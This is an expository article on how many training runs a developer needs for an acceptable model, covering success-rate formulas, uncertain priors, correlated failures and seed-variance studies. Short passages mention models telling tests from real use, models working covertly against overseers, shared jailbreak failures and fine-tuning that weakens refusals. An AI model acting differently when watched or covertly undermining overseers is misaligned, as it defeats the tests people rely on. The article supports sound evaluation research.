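# How Many Models Must Be Trained to Get an Acceptable One

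## The question and the basic calculation

Training a machine-learning model involves chance, so running the same training program twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Occasionally one works and the other does not. Someone who needs a model that meets a given standard can therefore train several and keep one that meets it. Elementary probability gives the number to train, and the calculation is the same whether the standard concerns accuracy, reliability or alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). The numbers that go into the calculation are much better known in some cases than in others.

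### Runs, recipes and criteria

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes. Large language models go through a long pretraining stage on broad data such as web text, then post-training stages that shape how the model behaves. One common form of post-training is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples. A training run ends with a candidate, a fully trained model that the developer might accept or reject. The run may start from random weights or include only the post-training of a base model that all the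 candidates share.

A recipe is everything that determines a run except its random draws: the data, architecture, procedure and settings. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, make a similar distinction for fine-tuned language models and count a change of training data as a change of recipe. Their results support this choice, since one of their recipes, built on the small language model BERT-base, never failed in 59 runs on question-answering data, while the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data.

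The success rate, p, is the probability that one run of a recipe yields an acceptable candidate. It is a property of the recipe rather than of a finished model, which is either acceptable or not. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar proposal for alignment in the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, which is to evaluate the process that trains the model because the model itself may be very hard to evaluate.

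A candidate is acceptable if it actually meets a set condition, called the acceptability criterion, regardless of its test results. In each run of their experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a detector of hallucinations, which are answers that a language model has made up. Their criterion was a balanced accuracy of at least 0.70 on a fixed set of 500 examples. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on sound answers and on made-up ones, so guessing scores about 0.50. With RoBERTa-large, another small language model, and 2,000 training examples, 47 of 59 runs met the criterion, so p is about 0.8.

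An alignment criterion might be that the model never works covertly against the people responsible for it, either in testing or in real use. A test score can't measure this directly, but the procedure for getting such a model can look the same as for a criterion that a score does measure. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, most of which produce misaligned models. The developer trains a model on one idea, tests it at the end, discards it if it fails, and repeats with another idea until a model passes.

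### From one run to many

If one run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Then the probabilities multiply, and all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each training run has probability p = 0.1 of producing an acceptable model, the chance that ten runs produce none is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

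To get a number of runs out of this, the developer chooses an allowed failure probability, δ, the largest tolerable chance that the whole procedure ends without an acceptable model. The requirement is then (1 − p)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality around:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

The answer is the smallest whole number that satisfies this.

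| Success rate p | Runs for δ = 5% | Runs for δ = 1% | Expected wait, 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |

For the RoBERTa-large detector, with p near 0.8, two runs are enough at δ = 5% and three at δ = 1%. A single run is enough only when p is at least 1 − δ.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the rule simplifies to n ≈ ln(1/δ)/p. That is about 3/p runs for δ = 5% and 4.6/p for δ = 1%, both slight overestimates. Making δ ten times smaller adds about 2.3/p runs, so going from 1% to 0.1% raises the total by half, whereas making p ten times smaller multiplies the total by ten. Not knowing whether p is 1% or 0.1% is therefore a much bigger problem for a developer than being undecided about δ.

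The last column of the table gives 1/p, the average number of runs needed by a developer who trains one candidate at a time and stops at the first acceptable one. For small p, the chance of having succeeded by run number 1/p is only about 63%, so n is the better figure for planning. With p = 0.1 and a ceiling of 29 runs, a developer who stops at the first success will use about 9.5 runs on average. Stopping early requires evaluating each candidate before the next run starts, and a developer who trains all the candidates in parallel will use all 29 runs.

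Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, take the formula from John Koza, who used it in 1992 for genetic programming, a technique that breeds computer programs by selection and variation. Koza wanted to know how much computation would solve a problem with 99% probability over several runs. Poli and Yilmaz apply the same measure to ordinary model training. To show why an average score cannot replace p, they invent two learning algorithms with the same mediocre average accuracy. The first reaches an acceptable accuracy in half its runs and does terribly in the rest, while the second produces the mediocre accuracy every time. The first is clearly better for somebody who can train repeatedly, because its chance of failing in all of seven runs is below 1% and the second never reaches an acceptable accuracy.

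Since p depends on the criterion, so does n, and a slightly stricter criterion can raise n sharply. In one of Poli and Yilmaz's experiments, a small neural network on a standard classification data set needed a single run to reach 96% accuracy on its training examples with 99% confidence. Reaching 99% accuracy with the same confidence required almost 500 runs, which implies a success rate of around 1% per run.

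### An acceptable model, or one of the best

The criteria so far have been fixed. A required balanced accuracy of 0.70, for example, doesn't change with the quality of the recipe. A relative criterion instead compares a model with the others the recipe would produce. It might require the model to be in the top 5% of everything the recipe would produce over endless runs. One run meets that requirement with probability 0.05 by definition, so a relative criterion has the advantage that the developer doesn't have to estimate p. The table then gives 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one such model, whatever the distribution of quality.

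However, the best models from a bad recipe can still be bad. Poli and Yilmaz tried 11 kinds of model on five data sets, and in 60% of the combinations, none of 7,800 attempts, spread over 200 seeds and 39 learning rates, reached the highest training-accuracy targets. Fifty-nine draws from such a pool would very probably include a model from its top 5%, but that model would still miss the target. The top-fraction guarantee is therefore useful to someone who wants to do about as well as a recipe allows, but it doesn't assure them of a particular level of accuracy, let alone an aligned model.

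In machine learning, this use of the formula goes back to random search for training settings. The developer draws each trial's settings, such as the learning rate or the size of the network, independently from a chosen range. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) defended this method against the then usual practice of trying every combination on a grid. They considered a target region that fills 1% of the space of possible settings. The probability that at least one of T random trials lands in that region is 1 − 0.99^T, regardless of the region's shape or the number of settings varied. As the table shows, 299 trials give a 95% chance.

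In practice too, eight random trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials on eight image-classification data sets. But each trial changes the recipe and not just the seed, so "the top 5%" here means the top 5% of the range the developer chose to search. When Bergstra and Bengio widened the range to include ways of preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grid consistently. The wider range contained better models, which searches of 64 or more trials found, but a smaller share of its models were good.

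The statistics are older still. Choi and colleagues use the numbers 59 and 459 in the reverse problem of how many runs without a failure it takes to vouch for a recipe. They cite a 1941 paper by the statistician S. S. Wilks for those sample sizes.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

To use the formula with a fixed criterion, the developer has to know p, which is usually unpublished. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models and found none that reported how often training fails. Estimating p requires its own training runs, and any error in the estimate causes an error in n.

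The success rate also has to be the same for every run. MacDermott's imaginary developer meets this condition if each attempt draws afresh from the whole list of ideas, because every attempt then has the same chance of success, equal to the average over the list. Actual alignment work is likely to look more like a plan that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out in 2025. Its staff would audit a model repeatedly during development. If they found signs of misalignment, they would rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, using what they had learned. Each attempt then has its own success rate, p₁, p₂ and so on. If the attempts are still independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The later rates may be higher if the developer learns from failure.

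The same plan also allows for attempts that keep failing in consistent ways, in which case the developer has to change course. Consistent failures suggest a common cause, which would break the assumption that attempts are independent. If a flaw in the data spoils every candidate, training more candidates on the same data will not help. Reusing a random seed can also make runs less independent. Of 198 randomly chosen model descriptions in the survey by Choi and colleagues, 110 listed a fixed seed, and in 92 of those the seed was 42. Ten runs with seed 42 on the same machine and software are nearly the same run repeated ten times.

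The time and money needed for training runs vary widely between models. Choi and colleagues completed 59 runs of BERT-base in under seven minutes, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Finally, the developer must be able to recognise an acceptable model. The formula gives the probability that at least one of the n candidates is acceptable, not the probability that the developer picks an acceptable one. With p = 0.1 and 29 runs, the batch will contain about three acceptable models on average and 26 unacceptable ones. A developer who can't tell them apart and picks at random gets an acceptable model 10% of the time, the same as with a single run. The other 28 runs help only through the acceptance test, the evaluation that decides whether the developer takes or discards a candidate. This test can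 reject acceptable candidates or pass unacceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable candidates that pass, and its false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable candidates that pass.

Testing a model on enough fresh examples with known answers will mostly establish whether it is accurate enough. Alignment is harder to establish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

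Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, account separately for drawing a good option and identifying it. They study how to choose from a practically endless supply of options, such as classifiers, using noisy measurements of quality. Their procedure can fail because it draws no option from the top fraction α, or because it draws one but the noise leads it to choose a worse one. They allot half of δ to each kind of failure, so they draw (1/α) ln(2/δ) options. For a model from the top 5% and an overall δ of 5%, they need 74 candidates instead of 59, not counting the effort of testing them.

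## When the success rate is uncertain or runs fail together

The basic calculation needs a single known success rate, p, but a developer usually has only a rough idea of it. Putting the average of the plausible values into the formula makes failure look less likely than it is, so the developer plans too few runs. A weakness shared by all the runs leads to the same error.

### Averaging over possible success rates

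Suppose a recipe either never works or works in 20% of runs, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The average p is 10%. If p were exactly 10%, 29 runs would all fail about 5% of the time. With this uncertainty about p, all 29 fail just over 50% of the time, because half of such recipes never work.

The correct method is to work out (1 − p)^n for each possible value of p and then average the results, giving more weight to the more probable values:

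P(all n runs fail) = E[(1 − p)^n]

Here E stands for the weighted average. For n above 1, the graph of (1 − p)^n against p is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average, so

E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − E[p])^n

The two sides are equal only if the developer knows p exactly or plans a single run. For two runs, the difference between them is the variance of p. For more runs, it depends on the whole distribution, as these four cases show:

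| Belief about p | Average p | All fail, 10 runs | All fail, 29 runs | All fail, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 10% | 35% | 4.7% | 0.003% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 74% | 67% | 59% |
| 30% chance of 0, otherwise 50% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the uniform case, the developer considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average of (1 − p)^n is then the area under its graph, which is 1/(n + 1). Reducing the failure probability to 5% takes 19 runs, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. If p were exactly 50%, five runs would be enough for the 5% target and seven for the 1% target.

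Pilot runs help, but the developer still has to correct for uncertainty about p. Suppose the developer starts from the uniform distribution and one of ten pilot runs succeeds. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, then gives a new distribution for p with a mean of 1/6. If p were exactly 1/6, 17 further runs would bring the probability that they all fail below 5%, and 26 would bring it below 1%. Averaging that probability over the new distribution raises the required numbers to 37 and 95.

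That new distribution is Beta(2, 10), from a family that statisticians often use for unknown probabilities. A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and average a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. When a is below 1, the density rises steeply towards p = 0. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), there is a 62% chance that p is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above 50%. This might suit a developer who thinks the recipe will probably fail almost every time but might work well. Although the average of p is 10%, there is about a 67% chance that 29 runs all fail, and it takes about 530 runs to have an even chance of at least one success.

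For any Beta distribution, the probability that all n runs fail is

E[(1 − p)^n] = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + n) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + n)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large n this is close to a constant times n^(−a), the constant being Γ(a + b)/Γ(b). With a known p, each extra run cuts the failure probability by the same proportion. With this power law, it takes a doubling of the runs to achieve a fixed proportional cut. A doubling halves the failure probability if a = 1, as in the uniform case, but reduces it by only 7% if a = 0.1.

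*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives the same formula for language models that make repeated attempts at a problem, averaging over problems of varying difficulty. On hard coding and mathematics problems, the exponent corresponding to a was typically about 0.35, so ten times as many attempts cut the average failure rate by a little more than half. These were repeated answers from one trained model, so the exponent for repeated training runs could be quite different.

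The power law also holds for distributions other than the Beta. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average probability that all n runs fail falls in proportion to n^(−a) exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). For large n, the result therefore depends on how likely very small values of p are. A few pilot runs reveal little about this, because ten failures in a row are 99% as likely with p = 0.1% as with p = 0.

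The last row of the table includes the possibility that the recipe can never succeed. If this has probability q, the chance that all n runs fail is

q + (1 − q) E[(1 − p)^n]

where the average now covers only the cases in which the recipe can work. With q = 30%, the failure probability never falls below 30%. A developer who has set δ at 5% cannot reach that target by rerunning this recipe, whatever the budget.

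### When to stop rerunning a recipe

Each failed run is evidence that p is low. After n failures and no successes, a Beta(a, b) prior for p becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the estimated chance that the next run succeeds is a/(a + b + n). If the developer starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), 19 failures lower this estimate from 50% to 4.8%. If the developer starts from Beta(0.1, 0.9), 29 failures lower it from 10% to 0.3%.

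Doctors face a similar problem when they decide how long a couple should try to conceive before starting investigation or treatment. Sozou and Hartshorne (2012), in *Time to Pregnancy*, give each couple an unknown chance of conceiving per menstrual cycle and use Bayes' theorem to revise it. In one of their examples, the chance of conceiving in the first cycle is 36.4%, and the chance that the couple is sterile is 5.0%. After one unsuccessful cycle, the chance of conceiving in the next cycle falls to 30.3% and the chance of sterility rises to 7.9%. The estimates change because a couple that fails to conceive is more likely to be one with low fertility, even though the couple's fertility is the same as before. Sozou and Hartshorne found the usual standard of 12 cycles reasonably robust, although a larger or smaller number may suit some populations better.

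The same arithmetic applies to the recipe in the last row of the table, which has a 30% chance of never working and otherwise works half the time. The chance that the next run succeeds is 35% at first, 27% after one failure, 18% after two and 11% after three. After five failures, there is a 93% chance that the recipe can never work.

Suppose the developer has plenty of other recipes with the same prospects and independent success rates. If a new recipe costs no more than a rerun, the developer should switch after every failure, since a new recipe always has a 35% chance of success. The probability that all n attempts fail is then 0.65^n, which is the basic formula with the average p. Seven different recipes bring it below 5%. Jensen's inequality therefore compares the failure probability of rerunning one recipe (the left side) with that of trying a new one each time (the right side).

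New recipes often cost more than reruns, for instance because they need new data or another round of pretraining. If the first run of a new recipe costs twice as much as a rerun, the cheapest policy in this example is to run each recipe up to two times before moving on. If it costs ten times as much, the limit rises to five.

### Shared causes

The advantage of switching recipes depends on the new one having a separate chance of working. Two recipes with different settings may still share training data, a training method, a pretrained base model or their developers' mistaken belief about what the model is learning. In alignment, every recipe's chance of working could depend on how hard the problem is. Many methods may work if it is fairly easy, but perhaps none of the available ones will if it is very hard. The average success rate across recipes is then uncertain too, and the developer has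 to average over its possible values.

A rough way to allow for shared causes is to replace n with a smaller, effective number of runs. In Levi's version, the i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent one, where a larger κ means stronger dependence. With κ = 1, 29 attempts count as about four independent ones, and at p = 10% they all fail about 66% of the time. Levi found that this formula fits the language-model results about as well as the Beta formula. It may therefore be impossible to tell from how failure declines with n whether the attempts depend on one another or the problems vary in difficulty.

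### The precedent in software engineering

Software engineers came across this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write N programs to the same specification. The computer runs them all and takes the majority output, which should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate work doesn't guarantee this. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If someone picks two programs and an input at random, the probability that both programs fail is

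E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. Programmers who never communicate will therefore still tend to fail together on the hard inputs. The earlier result for two training runs has the same form, with 1 − p in place of θ and the possible success rates in place of inputs.

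In one of their numerical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails with an average probability of 0.0002. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if programs failed independently. In another example, half or more of the programs fail on a few rare inputs. The failure probability of the majority vote then never falls below five in a million, however many programs vote.

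These figures were hypothetical, but Knight and Leveson (1986) soon tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to work separately, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

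The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, so the common faults didn't come from a single course or teacher.

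Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result, arguing that the experiment was small, that its testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published, and that the critics had never tested for independence. They also cited a NASA experiment in which 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the critics' own, again did not fail independently.

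This reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't settle how much N-version programming helps. A majority vote among three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, about one-seventeenth as often as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 0.0001%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also considered independence untenable and expected some gain from multiple versions, but reported no agreement on its size. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence where failures must be extraordinarily rare, as in aircraft control.

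### What it helps to vary

Deliberate variety can reduce shared failures. If two programs come from different methods, A and B, the probability that both fail is E[θ_A] E[θ_B] plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that joint failure can then, in theory, be less likely than if the programs failed independently. For training, this suggests choosing a second recipe that would work if the first one's main assumption were wrong.

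Recent experiments with AI-written programs give an idea of how much variety improves reliability in practice. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using 23 language models, five tools for running them and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 test cases. On the next million cases, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

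Changing the tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different tools. Still, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of model, programming language and prompt style. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, under three prompt styles. The researchers calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures a majority vote actually achieved. For groups of five programs, the share was 42% when all five shared a prompt style, 37% when they shared a language and 24% when they shared a model. Groups that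 mixed any of the three achieved 44%. Varying the prompt style therefore helped very little and varying the model helped most, but even mixed groups achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

If the acceptability criterion forbids any serious failure on particular inputs, candidates that share such a failure are all unacceptable. It therefore matters whether candidates trained on the same data all start from one pretrained model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 150 models given the same kind of post-training. Models from a single pretraining run had nearly the same safety failures, with an average correlation of 0.984. For models from separate pretraining runs, the correlation was 0.811 on the same data and 0.779 on different data. Repeating only the post-training with a new seed is thus unlikely to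 remove a safety failure that comes from the base model. A new pretraining run has a better chance, even on the same data, although many of the failures will probably remain.

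## Measurements of how much repeated training runs differ

A developer can estimate a recipe's success rate, p, by running the recipe many times and counting the acceptable candidates, but few people do this. In the largest recent count, from October 2026, Choi and colleagues ran 36 recipes 59 times each (2,124 runs). They found that recipes with good average scores often fail, and that p can change a lot with the data or settings. Their criterion for an acceptable candidate concerns accuracy. Studies of safety behaviour usually run each recipe one to five times, which is too few to estimate p with any precision.

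### A count of 2,124 runs

All 36 recipes train hallucination detectors, and a run again fails if its balanced accuracy is below 0.70. Each recipe pairs one of nine pretrained models, from BERT-base with 110 million weights to Qwen3-14B with nearly 15 billion, with one of four amounts of training data, from 100 to 2,000 examples. Each run has a new seed, which determines the examples drawn from a fixed pool, their order and the starting values of any new weights.

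For 27 of the recipes, the mean score over 59 runs was at least 0.70, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. Some of the 15 had a mean just above 0.70 and many runs just below 0.70. Others produced mostly excellent detectors and a few useless ones. RoBERTa-large with 2,000 training examples had a mean of 0.884, but almost none of its runs scored near that. Most scored about 0.97, while 12 fell below 0.70, several of them close to chance.

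Choi and colleagues also tested how far a developer could rely on the mean. They randomly split each recipe's runs into 29 for making a decision and 30 for checking it, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 48% of the cases where the mean of the 29 runs was at least 0.70, more than 10% of the other 30 runs failed. The median did no better. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean before comparing it with 0.70 reduced that 48% to 4%, but this rule is unreliable with few runs. It approved 16 recipes when applied to five runs and only 11 when applied to all 59. Five runs often include no collapse, and their standard deviation is then misleadingly small.

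Better settings can make failures much rarer. Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and 2% under another. The second recipe halved the learning rate, trained for longer, adjusted more of the network and used a different prompt. It is hard to tell which change helped because they were made together, though earlier research had recommended longer training at a lower learning rate. Qwen3-14B never failed under either recipe.

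New data can have the opposite effect, as BERT-base's many failures on dialogue data showed. BERT-base did better on summaries, with 5 failures in 29 runs, but the three other models moved to these tasks failed more than half the time on both kinds of data. The new recipes also had 75 training steps instead of 120, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, a developer can't assume that a success rate measured on one data set will hold on a related one.

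The number of failed runs also depends on the balanced accuracy required. With 500 training examples, none of the 59 RoBERTa-base runs failed when the requirement was 0.50, but 24 failed at 0.55, 30 at 0.60 and 46 at 0.70.

### Estimating a success rate from a count

Twelve failures in 59 runs is a failure rate of 20%, but the recipe's true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, Choi and colleagues use a bound that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose each run fails independently with probability b. The chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs is then

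P(at most k failures) = Σ C(N, j) b^j (1 − b)^(N − j), summed from j = 0 to k

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. This chance gets smaller as b gets larger. The upper bound, U, is the value of b at which the chance has fallen to a chosen error level, γ. If the true failure rate were above U, so few failures would occur with a probability below γ.

For 12 failures in 59 runs and γ = 10%, U is 28.6%. The developer can therefore be 90% confident that the recipe fails in at most 28.6% of runs, and so that p is at least 71.4%. The bound is valid for any number of runs and does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. The runs must be independent, and the developer must fix their number in advance and count all of them, including those whose models are discarded.

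The table below applies the bound to five of the recipes. Its last two columns give the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one acceptable candidate, based first on the observed success rate and then on the lower bound for p.

| Recipe | Failures | Observed p | Lower bound for p (90% confidence) | Runs needed, observed p | Runs needed, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, questions (500 examples) | 0 of 59 | 100% | 96.2% | 1 | 1 |
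| RoBERTa-large, questions (2,000 examples) | 12 of 59 | 80% | 71.4% | 2 | 3 |
| BERT-base, dialogue | 20 of 29 | 31% | 19.7% | 9 | 14 |
| RoBERTa-base, questions (500 examples) | 46 of 59 | 22% | 15.1% | 13 | 19 |
| RoBERTa-large, dialogue | 28 of 29 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 86 | 825 |

The uncertainty matters a lot when successes are rare, but hardly at all when a recipe usually works, because the developer then needs only a few runs in any case. For example, RoBERTa-large succeeded once in 29 runs on dialogue data, and the two estimates of the runs needed differ almost tenfold. Planning from the lower bound is very cautious. A developer who instead starts from a uniform prior and averages over the possible values of p, as in the previous section, would plan 103 runs.

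If no run fails, the sum has only one term, (1 − b)^N, and the bound becomes

U = 1 − γ^(1/N)

Five runs without a failure give U = 37%, so the recipe could still fail more than a third of the time. To show that the failure rate is at most ε, the developer needs

N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − ε)

clean runs. That is 22 when γ and ε are both 10%, 59 when they are both 5%, and 459 when they are both 1%.

This is the formula for finding one acceptable candidate, with ε in place of p and γ in place of δ. In both cases, the developer wants enough runs that an event with a small probability in each run is likely to happen at least once. A developer looking for a good model when p = 5% trains 59 candidates to find at least one, and gets about three on average. To check that a recipe's failure rate is at most 5%, the developer also trains 59 candidates, but looks for bad ones, because at least one would probably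 appear if the rate were higher.

The tolerable failure rate depends on how the trained models will be used. A developer who needs only one model and can recognise a good enough one can accept many failures. A company that automatically retrains a model for each customer may not check every result, so it needs failures to be rare.

A fairly reliable recipe may not pass this kind of check. With γ and ε both at 10%, a recipe passes if it fails at most twice in 59 runs. A recipe with a true failure rate of 5% has a 43% chance of passing, and would need 128 runs to raise that chance to 80%. Only nine of Choi and colleagues' 36 recipes passed at this level.

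### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93% of the examples on average.

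The researchers then tested sentences with the subject and object swapped. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. A model can do well on ordinary sentences by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails on the swapped sentences, and some runs depended on it much more than others.

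*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) found that differences between seeds were mostly noise. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the models that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second half. Their lead came from the particular images in the first half and barely predicted how well they would do on new ones.

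To separate noise from real differences in quality, Jordan compares two variances. The first is the variance of the test error across runs, V. The second is the variance to expect if mistakes on different examples are independent. With m test examples, of which example i fools a share e_i of the runs, that second variance is (1/m²) Σ e_i(1 − e_i). The estimated variance in true error rate, meaning the error rate on an endless supply of similar examples, is then

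(m / (m − 1)) × [V − (1/m²) Σ e_i(1 − e_i)]

Across runs of the image classifier, the standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points for test accuracy but only 0.033 points for the true error rate.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For BERT-base, the seeds in the top 15% on the validation data were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test data, so picking the best seed gained almost nothing. BERT-large's true error rate had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of BERT-base, because its fine-tuning was unstable. Fine-tuning it repeatedly and keeping the best model would bring a real improvement.

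Both studies can be right because their main results concern different kinds of test data. All successful runs of a stable recipe perform about equally well on inputs like the training examples, but they can differ on inputs that the training data barely cover. Jordan found the same pattern in 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan leaves the reason open. McCoy and colleagues think training probably has many solutions that work equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data.

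Extra seeds are therefore most useful when the recipe is unstable or when the criterion covers unfamiliar inputs. If the criterion covers unfamiliar inputs, the acceptance test has to include them too. The ordinary test scores of McCoy and colleagues' models differed by at most 1.2 points, too little to identify which ones would fail completely on swapped sentences. Alignment criteria usually cover unfamiliar inputs, since they concern what a model will do in situations not included in its training.

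The failures in the recipe-card study were too large to be noise of the kind Jordan describes. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived an approximation of the noise variance as the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. A detector that is wrong 3% of the time on 500 examples should therefore have a noise standard deviation of about half a percentage point. RoBERTa-large's failed runs scored at least 27 points below its typical score. For a detector close to the required 0.70, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so some of the narrower passes and failures might change with a new set of test examples.

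How much repeated runs differ depends on the task as well as the model. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the score across seeds was 0.07 points on the most stable task and about 18 on the least stable. None of the seeds, including the popular 42, did consistently better than the others across tasks, so a seed that does well on one task is not a reliable choice for another.

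Larger models can be unstable too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe for fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. Three runs give only a rough estimate, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek.

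### Safety behaviour across seeds

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much this depends on the seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of general instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

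Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama with about one billion weights fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap probably comes from randomness in the answers rather than in training, because the same model also got different scores when tested repeatedly.

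A nine-point gap between seeds could decide whether a candidate meets a strict limit, but fine-tuning did substantial damage with all five seeds. Changing the training data had a much larger effect than changing the seed. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own answers to the same questions, the fine-tuned models were far less harmful.

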